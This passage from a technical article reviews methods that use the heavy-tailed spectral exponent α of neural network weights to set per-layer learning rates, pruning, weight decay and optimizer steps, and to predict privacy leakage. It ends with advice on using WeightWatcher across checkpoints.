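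The penalties also push the weights in different directions. Training can reduce weighted alpha by shrinking the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, even if α stays the same. The Fréchet penalty is λ_max to the power −α, so it falls when λ_max grows. Both penalties did better than no penalty, by similar amounts, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to a heavier tail.

Most later methods use α to allocate quantities among the layers, such as the learning rate or the number of weights to remove, rather than penalizing α itself.

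### Learning rates for separate layers

Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, introduced TempBalance, which gives each layer its own learning rate. They assume that a layer with a large α is undertrained compared with the others and should take larger steps. Before each pass through the data, the method computes every layer's α and sets the learning rate of layer i to

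η · [s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) · (αᵢ − α_min) / (α_max − α_min)]

where η is the ordinary learning rate, α_min and α_max are the smallest and largest exponents in the network, and s₁ and s₂ are usually 0.5 and 1.5. With η = 0.1, three layers with invented exponents get these rates.

| Layer | α | Position between smallest and largest | Multiplier | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
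| B | 3 | 1/3 | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.150 |

Exponents of 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3 would give the same learning rates as any other three with the same relative spacing, because the rule uses only their relative positions. An estimator that is wrong by a constant factor therefore doesn't change the rates. But the rule can also give one layer three times the learning rate of another when their exponents differ by less than the fitting error. Because the rule has no target exponent, its success would not support the claim that α = 2 is ideal.

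Zhou and colleagues compared TempBalance with the usual single learning rate on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They also tried replacing α in the rule with two other metrics. The table shows each method's accuracy at its best learning rate, averaged over five runs.

| Network | One rate for all layers | Rates set by α | Rates set by weighted alpha | Rates set by spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
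| ResNet18 | 78.31 | 78.97 | 78.67 | 78.30 |
| ResNet34 | 78.98 | 79.89 | 78.87 | 78.92 |
| VGG16 | 74.59 | 74.96 | 74.42 | 74.29 |
| VGG19 | 73.26 | 73.77 | 73.41 | 73.04 |

α raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points, while the spectral norm gave no improvement in any network. Unequal learning rates are therefore not enough by themselves, and α must contain some useful information about how to set them. On CIFAR10 and a collection of house numbers, where the networks were already more than 93% accurate, the gains were at most 0.16 points. A penalty on large spectral norms, with a single learning rate, did better than TempBalance on two of the four CIFAR100 networks.

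Depth could explain part of the gain. In the ResNets, α settled at smaller values in early layers and larger ones in later layers, so TempBalance mostly gave later layers higher learning rates. A fixed schedule of learning rates that increase with depth might work as well. In their ablations, Zhou and colleagues varied the metric, the formula and the fitting method, but they did not test a depth schedule or a random assignment of the same rates.

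This method also calculates α differently from WeightWatcher. It uses the largest half of each layer's eigenvalues, whatever their shape, while WeightWatcher chooses the start of the tail by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. When Zhou and colleagues tried WeightWatcher's rule, accuracy on VGG16 fell to 74.46%, slightly below the result with a single learning rate, and the gain on VGG19 shrank to 0.1 points. In these tests, a stable measure of how widely the upper half of the spectrum spreads worked better than a more careful power-law fit.

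### Pruning language models

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero so that it needs less memory and computation. In *AlphaPruning*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) average α over the matrices in each block of a language model. They remove a larger share of the weights from blocks with a larger average, because they expect these blocks to have learned less and so to lose less when pruned. The formula for each block's share is almost the same as the one for learning rates, with an extra factor that fixes the total number of weights removed.

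Another method then chooses which individual weights to remove in each block. Wanda removes weights that are small or receive weak inputs, and SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. The table shows the perplexity (lower is better) of LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia text after pruning 70% of its weights. Before pruning, the perplexity was 5.68.

| How the pruning is divided among blocks | With Wanda | With SparseGPT |
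|---|---|---|
| Equally | 85.77 | 26.30 |
| By spectral norm | 246.84 | 29.01 |
| By Frobenius norm | 59.82 | 24.95 |
| By stable rank | 41.24 | 24.91 |
| By weighted alpha | 27.60 | 20.02 |
| By OWL | 24.57 | 19.49 |
| By α | 23.86 | 18.54 |

OWL, an earlier method, decides how much to prune from each block based on the unusually strong signals inside it. Allocation by α did slightly better than OWL in this model and clearly better in LLaMA-13B (14.21 compared with 17.17 when pruning with Wanda). The choice of metric again matters, since allocation by spectral norm was worse than equal pruning. Allocation by stable rank achieved about 72% of α's improvement with Wanda but only 18% with SparseGPT, so stable rank can replace α only in part.

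Depth is again a possible explanation. Both α and the stable rank are smaller in LLaMA-7B's early blocks than in its later ones, so both rules protect the early blocks. That could help regardless of α or the stable rank, because errors in early blocks affect everything that follows. Lu and colleagues compared their method with OWL and six older allocation methods, but their main comparisons do not include a rule based on depth alone.

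Another of their experiments counts against treating a small α as a general sign of importance. When they compressed LLaMA-7B by deleting its smallest singular values instead of individual weights, the opposite allocation worked better, with more compression in the blocks with heavier tails. This makes sense because a heavy-tailed matrix has much of its strength in a few directions and loses little when the others are removed. The right way to use α therefore depends on the compression method.

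The advantage also shrinks if the pruned model gets some further training. With SparseGPT, allocation by α lowered perplexity from 26.30 to 18.54 before this training, but only from 11.21 to 10.95 after it.

The further training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. *AlphaLoRA* (2024) describes a way to divide several such additions, called experts, among a model's layers. The method averages α over each layer's matrices and gives more experts to layers with a larger average, on the assumption that these layers have more to learn. *AlphaPruning*, by contrast, removes capacity from layers with a large α. Both rules are based on the view that those layers are undertrained, but each needs its own evidence, because a layer that loses little from pruning might also gain little from more experts.

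### Weight decay for separate matrices

*AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to weight decay. Every 500 steps, it sets each matrix's decay to between 0.67 times a base level and an upper limit of 3 or 5 times that level. Matrices with a larger α get stronger decay. The team trained LLaMA models on web text at three base levels. The table compares each method's best perplexity.

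| Weights in the model | Same decay for every matrix | Decay set by α |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 32.39 | 31.56 |
| 135 million | 22.99 | 22.55 |
| 350 million | 16.74 | 16.66 |
| 1 billion | 14.66 | 14.55 |

The gains are much smaller in the two larger models. In the small models, at least, the gains are not just chance. When He and colleagues repeated one comparison with six random seeds, the best average perplexity fell from 22.97 to 22.54, with standard deviations below 0.1.

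Some of the gain could come from more decay overall, because the rule can raise the base level up to fivefold but lower it only by a third. In the smallest model, at a base level of 0.000001, setting decay by α lowered perplexity from 33.03 to 32.61. Giving every matrix a decay of 0.000005, the most the rule could assign at that base level, lowered it to 32.56. The table's comparison of each method's best results is fairer, but the best uniform level for the smallest model was the highest of the three, so a higher one might have done better.

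He and colleagues also tested the size of the gradient, the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm in place of α. Most of these metrics also beat uniform decay, although α did best, so part of the benefit does not require α.

In these models, α also tends to be small for the query and key matrices in attention and large for the feed-forward matrices. He and colleagues cite earlier research in which tuning the decay separately for attention and feed-forward matrices improved training. A fixed split of this kind would be a simple baseline for testing whether measuring α adds anything, but their main comparisons do not include one.

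### A heavier-tailed version of Muon

HTMuon, from Pang and colleagues, changes the optimizer's steps without measuring α during training. It raises the singular values of the averaged gradient to a small power p, usually 0.125, whereas Muon makes the singular values of each step nearly equal. With p = 0.125, singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 become about 1.33, 1 and 0.75, so the step is still somewhat larger in directions where the averaged gradient is stronger.

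In LLaMA models with 60 million, 135 million, 350 million and 1 billion weights, HTMuon lowered perplexity by 0.92, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.16 compared with Muon. To save time, Pang and colleagues applied HTMuon only at every fifth step in the largest model. Most layers had a smaller α than with Muon, as intended, but their spectral and Frobenius norms were also smaller, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of α.

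In one ablation, Pang and colleagues replaced the gradient's singular values at every step with a fixed heavy-tailed sequence, in which the k-th largest value is k^(−0.25). This lowered perplexity by 0.28 and 0.58 in the two smallest models, so part of the gain does not depend on the gradient's own singular values.

The fixed sequence still gives the largest values to the gradient's strongest directions, though, and Pang and colleagues argue that the weak directions contain more noise. Reducing noise in each step could therefore improve the model, with a smaller α as a side effect. Their ablations do not include assigning the same sequence to the directions in random order. That test would help to show whether the improvement comes from the heavy tail or from reduced noise, because each step would have an equally heavy tail without favouring the stronger directions.

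HTMuon also adds a setting, a power whose best value depends on the task. On GPT-2, a power of 0.125 lowered perplexity from 22.46 to 22.20, but 0.25 raised it to 22.83, so making the steps more heavy-tailed helps only up to a point.

The basic version is also slow. It took 2.46 hours to train the smallest LLaMA model, compared with 0.67 hours for Muon. A faster approximation, applied every fifth step, took 0.71 hours but gave a smaller gain of 0.34.

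### Predicting privacy leakage

*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* uses spectra to estimate a different quality, how much a network leaks about its training data. A network can reveal whether a particular person's record was in that data, which matters if it was trained on, say, hospital records. Testing for this takes a lot of computation. LiRA, the attack used in the study, required training 64 additional networks, some with a given record and some without, to measure how the record's presence changes a network's outputs.

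The study covers 44 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR10 and 44 on Volkert, a dataset of numerical tables. The networks vary in depth, width, learning rate and weight decay. The study measures the attack's success with an overall score, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack, and a strict score. The strict score is the share of training records that the attack identifies while wrongly flagging only one in 1,000 other records. The table gives rank correlations with both scores.

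| Measure of the network | Overall, CIFAR10 | Overall, Volkert | Strict, CIFAR10 | Strict, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Generalization gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

The stable rank predicts overall leakage better than the generalization gap does, and it requires no data. The likely reason, suggested in the study itself, is size, since larger matrices tend to have a higher stable rank and larger networks have more capacity to memorize. Comparing only networks of the same width and depth would test this explanation.

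Heavy-tailed self-regularization associates a lower stable rank with better generalization, but in these results a higher stable rank went with higher accuracy on new data, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.57. More accurate networks also had higher overall leakage, and on the strict score, a smaller α went with more leakage in both datasets. Even if a smaller α did indicate better accuracy, the network would not necessarily be better in other respects.

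α may still be useful for choosing which networks to attack first. It ranked a high-risk network above a low-risk one about 75% of the time in both datasets, while the generalization gap did so 47% of the time on CIFAR10 and 79% on Volkert. With only 44 networks per dataset and no test on another kind of network, a favourable α is no reason to skip the attack.

### What can a user do with WeightWatcher?

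WeightWatcher is most useful for comparing the same layer across checkpoints (saved versions) of one network. The layer's shape stays the same, and the software version and fitting options should too.

Suppose the α of one feed-forward matrix stays near 3.2 for ten checkpoints and then jumps to 6.5. The jump may be a fitting error, so the user should first check how many eigenvalues are in the tail and how well the power law fits. If the spectrum itself has changed, a shuffle test can show whether a few very large weights are responsible. The training log may show a change in learning rate or data at the same point. Finally, the user should measure the model's performance on held-out data, since a changed spectrum doesn't necessarily mean a worse model.

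Comparing layers within one checkpoint is less reliable, but it can help to decide where to look first. It is best to compare matrices of the same type and shape, because it may be normal for a feed-forward matrix to have a larger α than an attention matrix.

WeightWatcher should not be used to certify a model as accurate, safe or private. The layer replacements by Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that a model can have a normal average α despite a broken layer, and that a layer the model hardly needs can have an unusual α.

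Using α to divide pruning or learning rates among layers is less risky, because the user can measure the result. It makes sense to compare it with an equal division and a simple rule based on depth or matrix type, and to keep whichever works best on held-out data. Picking the best of several rules can inflate the measured gain, so a final test on fresh data gives a fairer estimate.
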